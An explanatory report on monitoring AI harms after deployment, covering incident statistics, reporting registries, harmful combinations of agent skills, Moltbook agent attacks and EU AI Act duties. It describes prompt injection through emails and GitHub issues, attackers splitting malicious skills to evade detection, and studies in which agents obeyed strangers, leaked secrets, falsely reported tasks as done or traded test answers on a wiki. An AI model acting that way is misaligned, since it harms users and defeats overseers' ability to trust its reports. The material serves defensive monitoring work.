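- rare incidents
- rapid expansion without effective controls
- endemic, meaning persistently common, without effective controls
- endemic but with controls that reduce the harm
- rare, with effective controls

The news-based and mandatory data gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement.

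Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while California had at least one collision every month, so the phases could not match in those 46 months. They matched in 13 of the other 39. The dates given for the comparison span only 74 months, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but a small correction would not make the agreement strong.

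Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as evidence that growing use rather than growing danger accounts for the incidents. But the decline was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), so the rate may not have changed.

They conclude that experts should decide which phase a risk is in, with the statistics as one input. To show this can work, they read the news-based reports and picked three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Two of these matched important shifts in the mandatory data. But they also had the mandatory data when they picked the dates, so a fairer test would use experts who had not seen it.

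The phases also leave plenty of room for judgement. For deepfakes, the researchers' own six-phase rules gave "endemic and mitigated" for the period since March 2022, but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level. They may be right, but a different panel could use the same numbers to tell policymakers the opposite.

### Separating more use from more harm

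*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares two periods to estimate whether exposure to a risk grew and whether harm per unit of exposure grew. The two answers place the risk in one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

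If the data are too poor to establish either direction, the risk is "unclassifiable". Analysts must also state in advance who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count those in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, and compare 2024 with 2025.

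The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. A reader might take this as a sixfold increase in harm, although six of the twelve were safety tests or general accounts and did not describe individual cases. The researchers instead built their estimates from usage figures:

1. Weekly users of chatbots in the United States rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
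2. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. OpenAI also published how often its models gave undesired answers in such conversations. The researchers put the share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
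4. Multiplying month by month gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Exposure tripled while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The trajectory is therefore "mitigating", even though the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds. Both facts matter, because a company could truthfully advertise the falling rate while more people came to harm each year.

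The falling rate comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. These tests used difficult conversations, so 60% may be much too high for ordinary ones. The researchers also applied OpenAI's results to every other chatbot, including the companion characters popular with teenagers. Even if those other chatbots, which had about 40% of users by the end of 2025, had not improved at all, the overall share would still have fallen to about 44%.

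Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. The simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%. These weights are only a rough guide, because the simulation treated the errors as independent, although any error in the exposure estimate also affects the harm estimate.

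The same reasoning applies to tools for agents. Tool calls from ChatGPT users rose 98-fold between January and August 2026. If reports of harm from those tools had risen tenfold over the same period, reports per call would have fallen by about 90%, but someone who saw only the reports would think the tools had become more dangerous.

### Reports from the people affected

News coverage favours dramatic cases, and many users who have a bad experience don't tell anyone who can act on it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a system more like drug safety surveillance, in which anyone affected by a particular AI product could report a problem at any time. The organisation running the system would combine the reports as they arrived and act when a pattern emerged. The researchers found no public system of this kind in mainstream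 use for AI.

Social media worked as a cruder reporting system in April 2025, after OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the model flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicine. OpenAI withdrew the change after about a week. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter combined the reports by showing that many people had the same problem. The flattery was also funny and easy to demonstrate. Accounts of people who developed delusions over weeks of conversation appeared on Reddit at about the same time and led to no comparable response, though OpenAI could not have fixed that problem just by restoring an older model.

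Collecting complaints achieves little unless somebody looks for patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action that came from analysing the complaints together. VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, exists to find such patterns. Doctors first noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the added risk was limited to younger men, which a single overall rate would have hidden.

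The more often a registry checks its reports for signs of harm, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If it ran 20 independent tests on a harmless skill, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 64% chance of at least one. Twenty daily checks of a growing set of reports would not be independent, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. Dai and colleagues recommend statistical tests designed for repeated checks.

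The response to a problem also depends on who runs the monitoring. A company can correct its own product quickly, but it can also ignore or conceal what it learns. An outside group can apply public pressure, though it knows less about the product and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues describe an intermediate case, a hospital system that collected doctors' comments on an AI tool that writes medical notes. The hospital system didn't make the tool, but it could warn its doctors about particular errors and pass the comments to the developer. A trade association could do the same for accounting firms that use similar agents.

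### What AI providers can see in usage data

AI companies have evidence similar to Sentinel's health records, because they process conversations from people who never file a complaint. OpenAI's 0.15% figure comes from analyzing such conversations. OpenAI had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, so 0.15% is about 1.3 million people a week, far more than any incident database could reveal.

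Anthropic's system, Clio, is meant to find patterns that nobody thought to search for. Dai and colleagues describe how Clio sorts a batch of conversations into groups with similar content, and Claude then labels each group. Staff can study the labels without reading the conversations, which protects users' privacy. But staff who see only the labels may miss a rare harm inside a large group of ordinary conversations. If the company also hides very small groups because their labels could identify someone, it may hide the earliest cases of a new harm.

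Usage data show what people discussed, so they can miss harm that nobody mentioned. A client who pays an invoice into the wrong account may not mention it to the accounting firm's agent. A model provider can see the text that passes through its model, but not what a skill's script does on the user's computer. The registry has a rough count of how many people downloaded the skill, but no record of what happened afterward.

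The agent's maker is better placed to find harm, because its software loads each skill and could record its content hash alongside later events, such as a leaked access key. The maker could then publish only totals. Suppose such a leak normally follows one session in 10,000. The maker would expect ten leaks in 100,000 sessions with a particular skill. Twenty or more would occur by chance only about 0.35% of the time, so twenty would be a good reason to investigate.

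But if the company ran this test on 10,000 harmless skills, about 35 would fail by chance. For a skill with 1,000 sessions, the company would expect only 0.1 leaks and could learn almost nothing. Active surveillance therefore works best for popular components, which account for much of the exposure. It would probably miss an attack on a few chosen victims.

### Attackers and false reports

A serious objection to borrowing methods from drug safety is that attackers, unlike medicines, change their behaviour to avoid detection. The harm a medicine does can also change, though, because a factory can produce a bad batch or people can start to abuse an old drug. The European Medicines Agency recommends watching for sudden rises in reports for these reasons. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* describes a test of this approach on 13 past concerns. The algorithm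 detected eight, including every manufacturing defect, even though the reports it used described only the harm to patients and not the defect. However, none of these cases involved an opponent trying to stay hidden.

Speed is a bigger problem. Validation studies of drug signals have used monthly checks, although regulators sometimes check more often. A check every 30 days would have had a 73% chance of falling within the 22 days when the skills on skills.sh were harmful, and a 0.35% chance of falling within the two and a half hours of the LiteLLM attack. Even continuous checking would have worked only if victims had noticed the theft and reported it in time.

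Attackers can also publish copies of a skill under different names so that reports are split among them. If the 20 credential reports in the earlier example were spread evenly over ten copies, each copy would have two reports and fall below the minimum of three. Drug regulators often pool reports for all products that contain the same active substance. A registry could likewise pool reports for skills that share code, a publisher or an outside web address, although this would become less effective if attackers learned to vary those too.

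Measuring exposure is harder still when the harm is deliberate. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams because attackers don't disclose how many people they target and most failed attempts go unreported.

For many attacks, one detailed report is more useful than a statistical signal. PyPI could act on LiteLLM because somebody could open the files and confirm that they stole passwords. Statistics help more with accidental harms such as the wrong bank details, where each case looks like an ordinary mistake and nobody is covering it up.

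Anyone can submit a false report, and Dai and colleagues compare the danger to *review bombing*, in which crowds post bad reviews to damage a product. The thresholds for a PRR offer little protection. Suppose a harmless skill has 100 honest reports, two of which concern lost credentials, the same share as for other skills. A competitor could raise the skill's PRR to 2.9 and produce a signal by adding four fake credential reports. Hiding a real problem takes many more fake reports. The maker of the skill with 20 credential reports out of 100 would need just over 400 fake complaints about other things to bring its PRR below 2.

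Raising the minimum number of cases makes a false accusation harder to mount. To limit false alarms, the European Medicines Agency already prefers this to raising the required ratio. But it delays the discovery of real harms in components with few users. A registry could instead accept reports only from agents that had recorded loading the skill, and count one report per installation. An attacker could still install the skill on hundreds of rented machines, but that costs more than submitting false reports through a form.

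The most important protection is for a signal to trigger an investigation rather than automatic removal. In the example of the four fake reports, a reviewer could read the skill, run it in isolation and ask the people who complained for their logs. If the registry quarantined every skill with a high PRR before review, anyone could block a competitor's skill with four fake reports.

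## Harm from combinations of components and from interacting agents

A product can cause harm even if each of its components is safe on its own, because some harms require two components. Scanners check one component at a time, and users who report harm usually name only one. Both practices rely on the seldom-stated assumption that a product is safe if all its components are.

Suppose the accounting firm's office agent has an expenses skill that may read private files and a minutes skill that may send messages. The firm forbids any single skill to do both, because such a skill could send the files to a stranger. Neither skill breaks this rule, but the agent uses both, so it can read a client's tax return and send it out. A stranger could prompt it to do so by hiding instructions in an email that the agent sorts. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of access to private data,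 exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

The simplest case is harm from combined permissions inside one agent. Harm can also arise when agents with different owners interact, or when many products fail together because they share a model or component. The firm's technician can list all the permissions in her own agent, but she sees only her side of an exchange with a client's agent and doesn't know which other firms use the same model.

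### How often two safe skills make a risky pair

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked at how common such pairs are. They searched 1,520 ClawHub skills for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network and starting other programs, and listed ten dangerous combinations of these abilities. Let Cap(*A*) be the set of abilities of skill *A*, and *F* a dangerous combination.

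- The rule for single skills flags *A* if *F* ⊆ Cap(*A*), meaning that *A* has every ability in *F*.
- The rule for pairs flags *A* and *B* if *F* ⊆ Cap(*A*) ∪ Cap(*B*), meaning that the two have every ability in *F* between them.

Only 651 skills passed the first rule. They form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs, and the second rule flagged 47,075 of those, or 22%.

Most of the flags were wrong, often because the search treated a sentence in a skill's documentation as evidence of a real ability. Two language models and then one person reviewed 200 flagged cases, and about 18% were confirmed after weighting for how common each combination was. The most common combination, reading files and sending data, was confirmed in only 2 of 20 cases. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the pairs carry a real risk, assuming that flags on the same pair tend to be right or wrong together. The human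 reviewer saw the models' verdicts before deciding and never overruled them when the two models agreed, so the 18% may largely reflect the models' verdicts.

More than half of the collection, 869 skills (57%), had a dangerous combination of abilities within a single skill. Somebody who picked just five skills at random from the whole collection would have a 1.4% chance of avoiding all 869. Checking pairs therefore adds little for people who install whatever they like, but it adds more for a firm that already refuses skills with too many abilities. If 4% of pairs among the other 651 skills are risky, somebody who picked ten of those skills at random would have about two risky pairs out of 45.

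The risk also depends on the agent's own permissions. Pandey and colleagues point out that installing a skill gives an agent no privilege that its session lacked. If the office agent can already open any file and contact any address, the two skills add instructions but no new powers. Wang and colleagues' control experiment fits this view. They asked six models to download and run a script, varying only which skills appeared in the models' instructions. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with a pair the rule had flagged. These models had no tools, so the experiment measured only what they said they would do.

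Adding up the permissions of an agent's skills is most informative when the agent gives each skill only the access it needs. The total then limits what the skills can access together, and a new skill can raise that limit.

### Skills that pass information to each other

A skill can also cause harm through what it tells the agent, which may then act on the information while using another skill. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested three versions of this problem in a sandbox with mock systems:

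- One skill finds a target, such as a file with open permissions, and another can change or upload it.
- A security skill approves something, and the agent then has to decide whether to install a harmful skill.
- A skill offers non-binding advice, and the agent then has to approve or refuse a risky request.

In the first two tests, the researchers counted a trial only if the mock system changed, so merely describing a harmful action did not count.

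| Test | Cases | Average harmful outcomes without the other skill's output | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | 150 | 1.4% | 33.6% |
| Approval by a security skill | 401 | 1.1% | 83.9% |
| Non-binding advice | 118 | 15.7% | 34.0% |

The rate in the first row is low partly because a trial counted only if the agent found a target and then acted on that same target, which is hard to do with half of the tools. The 33.6% is more informative, but it averages nine models that behaved very differently. Claude Opus 4.5 caused no harm in this test, while GPT-5.4 caused harm in 4.4% of trials, its successor GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, and DeepSeek-V4 in 91.5%.

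In the third test, an ordinary description of a related task, without a second skill, raised approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%, which is over 60% of the total rise. The second test is the most worrying for registries, because a reviewer's "Pass" label resembles the approval that the security skill gave. After seeing that approval, four of the five models installed the harmful skill in at least 96% of trials, and the fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in 25%.

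*Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes an attack similar to the office agent's case. Someone planted an instruction in a GitHub issue, a public report of a software problem. An agent retrieved the issue, the text remained in the agent's saved conversations, and the instruction later came back into its context. The agent had permission to read those conversations and to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Its user had never agreed to send anything to the recipient the attacker named, but permission to send messages doesn't usually specify the recipients. This attack was a demonstration, and all the harm in Xie and colleagues' tests was simulated.

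### Narrowing the search among 2.3 billion pairs

There are too many combinations to test them all. The 67,453 ClawHub skills in the dataset that Koc and colleagues published form about 2.3 billion pairs and about 51 trillion groups of three. At one second per pair, a single computer would need about 72 years to test all the pairs.

Nobody will install most of these pairs together, so a tester with installation data can skip them. If 100,000 people each have 20 skills, each person has 190 pairs, and together they have at most 19 million different pairs, less than 1% of the total. Without such data, a tester could start with the most popular skills. The top tenth of ClawHub's skills drew 47% of downloads and form about 1% of all pairs. If people chose skills independently, those pairs would make up about 22% of the pairs on users' machines (0.47 × 0.47). In practice people choose related skills,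 such as those for accounting, so the agents' own records would be a better guide than download counts.

*Permission analysis* groups skills by what they can do. If a skill can either have or lack each of eight abilities, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible profiles. A tester then has to consider 32,896 pairs of profiles, including each profile paired with itself, however many skills the registry lists. Wang and colleagues used this method to build a checker that compares a new skill with everything already installed in under a millisecond.

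The profiles have to come from the skills' files, because authors' declarations are unreliable. Pandey and colleagues found that 59% of the skills that declared any tools understated what they could do, and on ClawHub the figure was 88%. An author has little reason to be thorough, since the declaration only spares the user some confirmation prompts and doesn't restrict the skill.

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labelled what each skill puts out, such as passwords or unchecked text from the web, and what sensitive actions it can take with what it receives, then used nine rules to match dangerous outputs with dangerous inputs. In an audit of the 2,500 most-downloaded ClawHub skills, 499 had at least one of the nine risks, and the researchers drew a network of 75,373 links among them. A link means only that two skills share a type of risk, although the paper describes the network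 as a landscape of cascading risks. A type shared by 250 skills produces 31,125 links by itself, even if none of those skills ever passes anything to another. The number of links therefore doesn't measure how many pairs are dangerous, but the audit is still a useful list of skills to examine.

*Runtime records* show which combinations agents actually use. Badhe and Tiwari classify unsafe combination as a threat that arises during execution, after the checks on a skill's files have finished. An agent's software could record which skill led it to read a file and which led it to send a message, and ask the user to confirm when data passes from one skill to the other. In the office agent, this would happen every week for legitimate reasons, so the technician would probably require confirmation only when client files are going to a new address.

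A model can propose likely cases of harm from combinations that nobody has used yet. *X-AgentRed* (2026) simulates 30 services with 914 tools and has a model write 250 scenarios for each agent under test. The users in these scenarios make only harmless requests, and a case counts as harmful only if two other models both classify it as harmful.

Medicine narrows the search for drug interactions in much the same way. Some 1,500 drugs would form over a million pairs, too many to test each one in a trial. Laboratory tests show which liver enzymes break down a drug, and two drugs that need the same enzyme might interact, as might two skills with complementary permissions. Prescription records show which drugs people take together, and health records show what happened to those people. In 2011, Tatonetti and colleagues searched side-effect reports sent to the FDA and came to suspect that paroxetine,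 an antidepressant, raises blood sugar when taken with pravastatin, a cholesterol drug. Hospital records then showed that blood sugar rose by an average of 19 mg/dl in patients who took both. Patients who took only one had no such rise.

The effects of combining skills vary more between models than the effects of combining drugs usually vary between people. In Xie and colleagues' test of nine models, rates ran from 0% to 91.5% with the same skills. A result for a pair of skills therefore applies only to the model tested, and may no longer hold if either skill or the model changes. An attacker can also design two skills that pass inspection separately but cause harm together, whereas a drug company has no reason to design drugs this way.

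### Agents with different owners

When two agents belong to different people, nobody may be able to see the whole interaction. In a harmless early case in 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs to price the same book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the competitor's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each formula made sense by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27% a round. The biologist Michael Eisen watched it pass $23 million before somebody intervened.

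*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, calls this kind of failure *miscoordination*, in which agents with compatible goals still get a bad result. It also describes *conflict*, in which agents' goals clash, and *collusion*, in which agents cooperate against the interests of others. The accounting firm's agent and a client's agent would be miscoordinating if each kept moving a meeting to suit the other. The agents of several accounting firms would be colluding if they learned to keep fees high, even if no owner had asked them to. The report draws on older trading software, laboratory games and hypothetical cases as well as on current agents. It makes a good case that these failures can happen but gives little indication of how often they do.

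*Agents of Chaos* (2026) comes closer to real use. For two weeks, twenty researchers made friendly and hostile requests to agents that had their own email accounts, files, chat access and command lines in a live laboratory. The paper describes eleven cases, in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and picked up unsafe practices from other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The agents really took these actions, but the researchers provoked many of them and selected the cases, so the study can't show how often such actions occur.

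### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has the largest public group of agents that researchers have observed. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, and many can install skills and run commands on their owners' machines. A malicious post could therefore do damage well beyond the site.

In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security company 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. The model rated 18.28% as harmful, but most of these were "manipulative", a category the company warns may be too broad. Malicious posts, such as attempts to obtain passwords or get agents to install untrusted skills, made up 1.48% of all posts. At that rate, an agent that read 50 posts at random would have about a 52% chance of seeing at least one. The study counted posts, which measures exposure to attacks but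 not how many agents obeyed.

Agents may also see malicious posts more often than they would in a random sample of posts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that hostile posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones. Of the attacks, 31.9% relied on persuasion and 3.7% on hidden instructions.

Hostility on Moltbook seems to have spread only a short way. According to *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, early hostile posts led to more conflict in later replies, but agents usually left the discussion before it escalated. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. In 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply. Because long discussions were rare, Moltbook is weak evidence, in either direction, about agents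 that work together for weeks on a shared task.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also found working secrets, including access keys, in public posts. This is the clearest harm anyone has observed on the site, because the owner of a published key has to replace it even if no one else has used it. The other Moltbook findings concern attempted attacks and the agents' general behaviour.

### Many products that fail together

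Moltbook also shows that agents can act in a coordinated way even when they hardly communicate with each other. Each agent fetches a shared instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and follows it. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instructions to compare the agents' behaviour before and after six changes to the files. After a redesign of the shared file around 1 March, the number of posts fell by 48%. After an earlier change to another file, which introduced a test for new posts and relaxed the advice on whom to follow, the number rose by 160%. Other events may have contributed to both shifts. Anyone who took control of the shared file could have sent a malicious instruction to every active agent within half an hour.

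When many agents depend on the same component, the average amount of harm stays the same but is concentrated in fewer events. Suppose 1,000 accounting firms use agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given month. If the failures are independent, about ten firms will have one each month, and their clients can turn to the other 990. If all the firms use the same model and the failure comes from that model, all 1,000 will fail at once in one month out of 100 and none will fail in the other 99, which is still an average of ten firms a month.

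Research on *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many organisations make decisions with the same system, began with hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that competing employers who all adopt the same algorithm can end up with worse staff overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. Part of the reason is that when employers judge independently, a good candidate overlooked by one can still be hired by another. If five employers each wrongly reject a good candidate 10% of the time, all five will reject her in 1 in 100,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but in 1 in 10 cases if they share a single algorithm.

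Buying from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A language model that reviews skills may therefore miss the same hidden instruction that later misleads the agent.

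A common component also has advantages. More people examine it, and one repair reaches everyone. If a shared model fails in 0.1% of months and each model in a varied collection of weaker ones fails in 1%, the shared model causes a tenth as much harm on average. Whether that is worth the risk of a simultaneous failure depends on what the products do. If a thousand firms misfile their minutes on the same day, they can correct them the next morning, but if they all pay a false invoice, they may not recover the money. A monitor could count how many products depend on each model, skill or shared file, and watch the most widely used ones more closely. Makers could also send each update to a small share of users first, so that a bad one doesn't reach everyone at once.

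### Identifying agents and recording what they do

Investigating any of these failures requires knowing which agents took part, and this was hard to establish on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 people's accounts were behind the site's 1.5 million claimed agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found that nearly all of the 106,916 linked accounts on the social network X controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had neither a picture nor a description, so one person could have opened many of them.

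Li tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were directing. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, so Li measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the time between its posts by the average time. A ratio below 0.5 suggested that the agent was autonomous, and a ratio above 1 suggested that a person was involved. By this measure, 15.3% of 9,838 agents were autonomous and 54.8% were under human influence.

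The second figure may be too high. Zerhoudi and colleagues' archived files show that Moltbook shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, during Li's two weeks of data. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for a week and then every half hour for five days would score about 1.2, so Li's method would attribute its posts to a person.

The problem also occurs outside Moltbook. In September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described a Reuters report that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test.

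Researchers have proposed three kinds of record to make such questions easier to answer. An *agent identifier* shows others which agent they are dealing with and who is responsible for it. An *agent index* is a public list of agents with facts about how their makers built and tested them. An *activity log* records what an agent received, which tools it used and what it sent. Chan and colleagues argued for identifiers and logs in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). *The AI Agent Index* (Casper and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 agents and found that fewer than one in ten had a reported outside safety evaluation.

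Suppose a client's agent pays a false invoice that appears to come from the accounting firm. An identifier on the message would show whether the firm's agent sent it. The firm's log would show which skill supplied the bank details, and other firms could search their own logs for the same version of that skill. Without these records, each side might reasonably blame the other.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev and colleagues, argues that very general abilities may first appear in a network of specialised agents that trade tasks, rather than in one powerful model, so testing each model would miss them. The paper proposes controlled markets in which agents must have an identity and a reputation, auditors can inspect transactions, and operators can halt trading if something goes wrong. However, agents already deal with each other on the open web, where no operator controls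 who joins. Reputation also means little if an owner can abandon a name with a bad reputation and register a new one, so the markets would need the reliable identifiers that Moltbook lacked.

The most serious objection to logs is privacy. A full log of the office agent would contain clients' tax returns, and a central store of such logs would tempt thieves and governments. The usual reply is that each owner can keep their own log, delete it after a fixed period and hand over only the relevant part after an incident. An agent could also use a different identifier with each business, so that businesses couldn't combine their records to follow its owner. The issuer could still connect the identifiers if a court required it. These measures reduce the danger but leave the issuer with considerable power over people who need agents for their work.

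The cost of storing logs is a weaker objection. An agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day, at five kilobytes each, produces under two gigabytes a year, which costs a few cents a month to keep. Reading the logs costs more. A million such agents would produce five terabytes a day, so investigators would have to rely on software to choose what to examine and deal with all its false alarms.

Evasion is a harder objection to answer, because anybody can run an open-weight model without an identifier, copy somebody else's identifier or switch off the log. Supporters reply that identifiers can be useful without being universal. For example, a bank could refuse payments from unidentified agents and still let them read its opening hours. This protects the bank, but it wouldn't stop agents from trading answers on an abandoned wiki. Logs also need protection from the agents themselves, since some agents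 in *Agents of Chaos* reported work they had not done. The software around an agent should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

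## Who has a duty to monitor, and who has the power to act

A log can show which skill supplied the wrong bank details, but somebody has to read it and switch the skill off. Responsibility for a component has four parts, which different people may hold: seeing a problem, having a duty to look for it, being able to stop it, and being liable for the harm.

All four are separate for the accounting firm's invoice skill. The bookkeeper who wrote it can correct it, but she doesn't know who uses it. A registry that indexes her repository can detect each new version but can't delete the file. The firm's technician can switch the skill off within a minute, but she sees only one firm's invoices. If a client pays a thief, the client will probably blame the firm, which wrote none of the instructions.

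| Party | What it can see | Duty to look | What it can stop | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component maker | Its own code, and complaints that reach it | Rarely | Future versions | Mostly through contracts, if the component is free |
| Base-model developer | Text that passes through models it hosts | For the most powerful models | Access to hosted models | For a defective model that it sells |
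| Registry | Listed versions and users' reports | No general duty | New installs from its site | Little, until it knows of a problem |
| Product builder | Its product's behaviour, if it keeps logs | For high-risk products | The component's use in its product | For the whole product, including free parts |
| User | Results on its own machines | For high-risk products | Its own installation | To its own clients |
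| Government | What companies and the public report | For the companies its laws cover | Sales, by ordering a withdrawal | Seldom |

The last column partly reflects the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free software that people supply outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in it. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so the accounting firm couldn't use it to recover stolen money and would have to rely on its contracts.

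Registry contracts tend to give the operator the power to remove software without a duty to monitor it. Under the terms of its software directory, Anthropic may remove any listed skill or server at any time for any reason, but is "not obligated to monitor" them. Makers must cover any claims against Anthropic that arise from their software, and must have a way to receive reports of security weaknesses. An earlier Anthropic policy for MCP servers described both initial and ongoing reviews, so the company does review software, but users can't require it to continue.

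### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places monitoring duties mainly on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models and on companies that sell high-risk systems.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It has applied since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Providers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks and protect them from attack. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Enforcement began in August 2026.

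Most providers are expected to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules. Its Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release and suggests, among other things, collecting user feedback and watching software repositories for signs of how people use a model. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the measure requires providers to analyse the data but doesn't specify a method. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, adds that following the Code doesn't give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would.

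Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from the businesses that use it (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*). Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. It must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which can include harm in several member states (European Commission's *Article 73*).

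In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the original start date of 2 August 2026 for the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73, but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the duties have practically nothing to apply to. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

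Even after those dates, a system already on the market will generally stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly. The amendment doesn't settle whether a new version of one skill inside a product counts as a significant change. A product builder could therefore receive hundreds of small updates without knowing which, if any, brought the product under the law.

The time limits are also long compared with how long software attacks last. A provider may take up to 15 days to report, and the authority then has seven days to act. The password-stealing skills on skills.sh were harmful for 22 days, exactly as long as both limits combined. But the law requires a report as soon as the provider finds a likely causal link, so a careful provider would report sooner.

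### Suppliers and people who modify models

The maker of a component has few duties under the AI Act unless it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes one if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the accounting firm started using its office agent to rank job applicants after December 2027, the firm could become a provider and have to monitor the agent and report serious incidents.

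The original provider would normally have to give the firm documentation, information about known faults and access for testing. But it owes no such help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it could do with one sentence in its terms.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or other part, setting out the information and technical access the supplier will give. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that this rule is meant to let providers comply when they depend on other companies' parts. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking it.

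Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages them to document their work. The exemption protects volunteers, but it leaves a product builder with no legal right to information from the author of a free skill.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on modifying general-purpose models, someone who fine-tunes a model generally becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so if the original learned from nine trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the fine-tuner would need about three trillion. A collection of office letters with ten million tokens is 300,000 times too small. Compressing a model usually takes even less computing power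 than fine-tuning, so the large redistributors on Hugging Face would not reach the threshold either.

The computing-power threshold means that thousands of hobbyists don't have to write safety documentation. But computing power is a poor measure of how much safety a model loses, because training on 100 harmless examples removed most of a Llama-2 model's safeguards in an experiment by Hsiung and colleagues.

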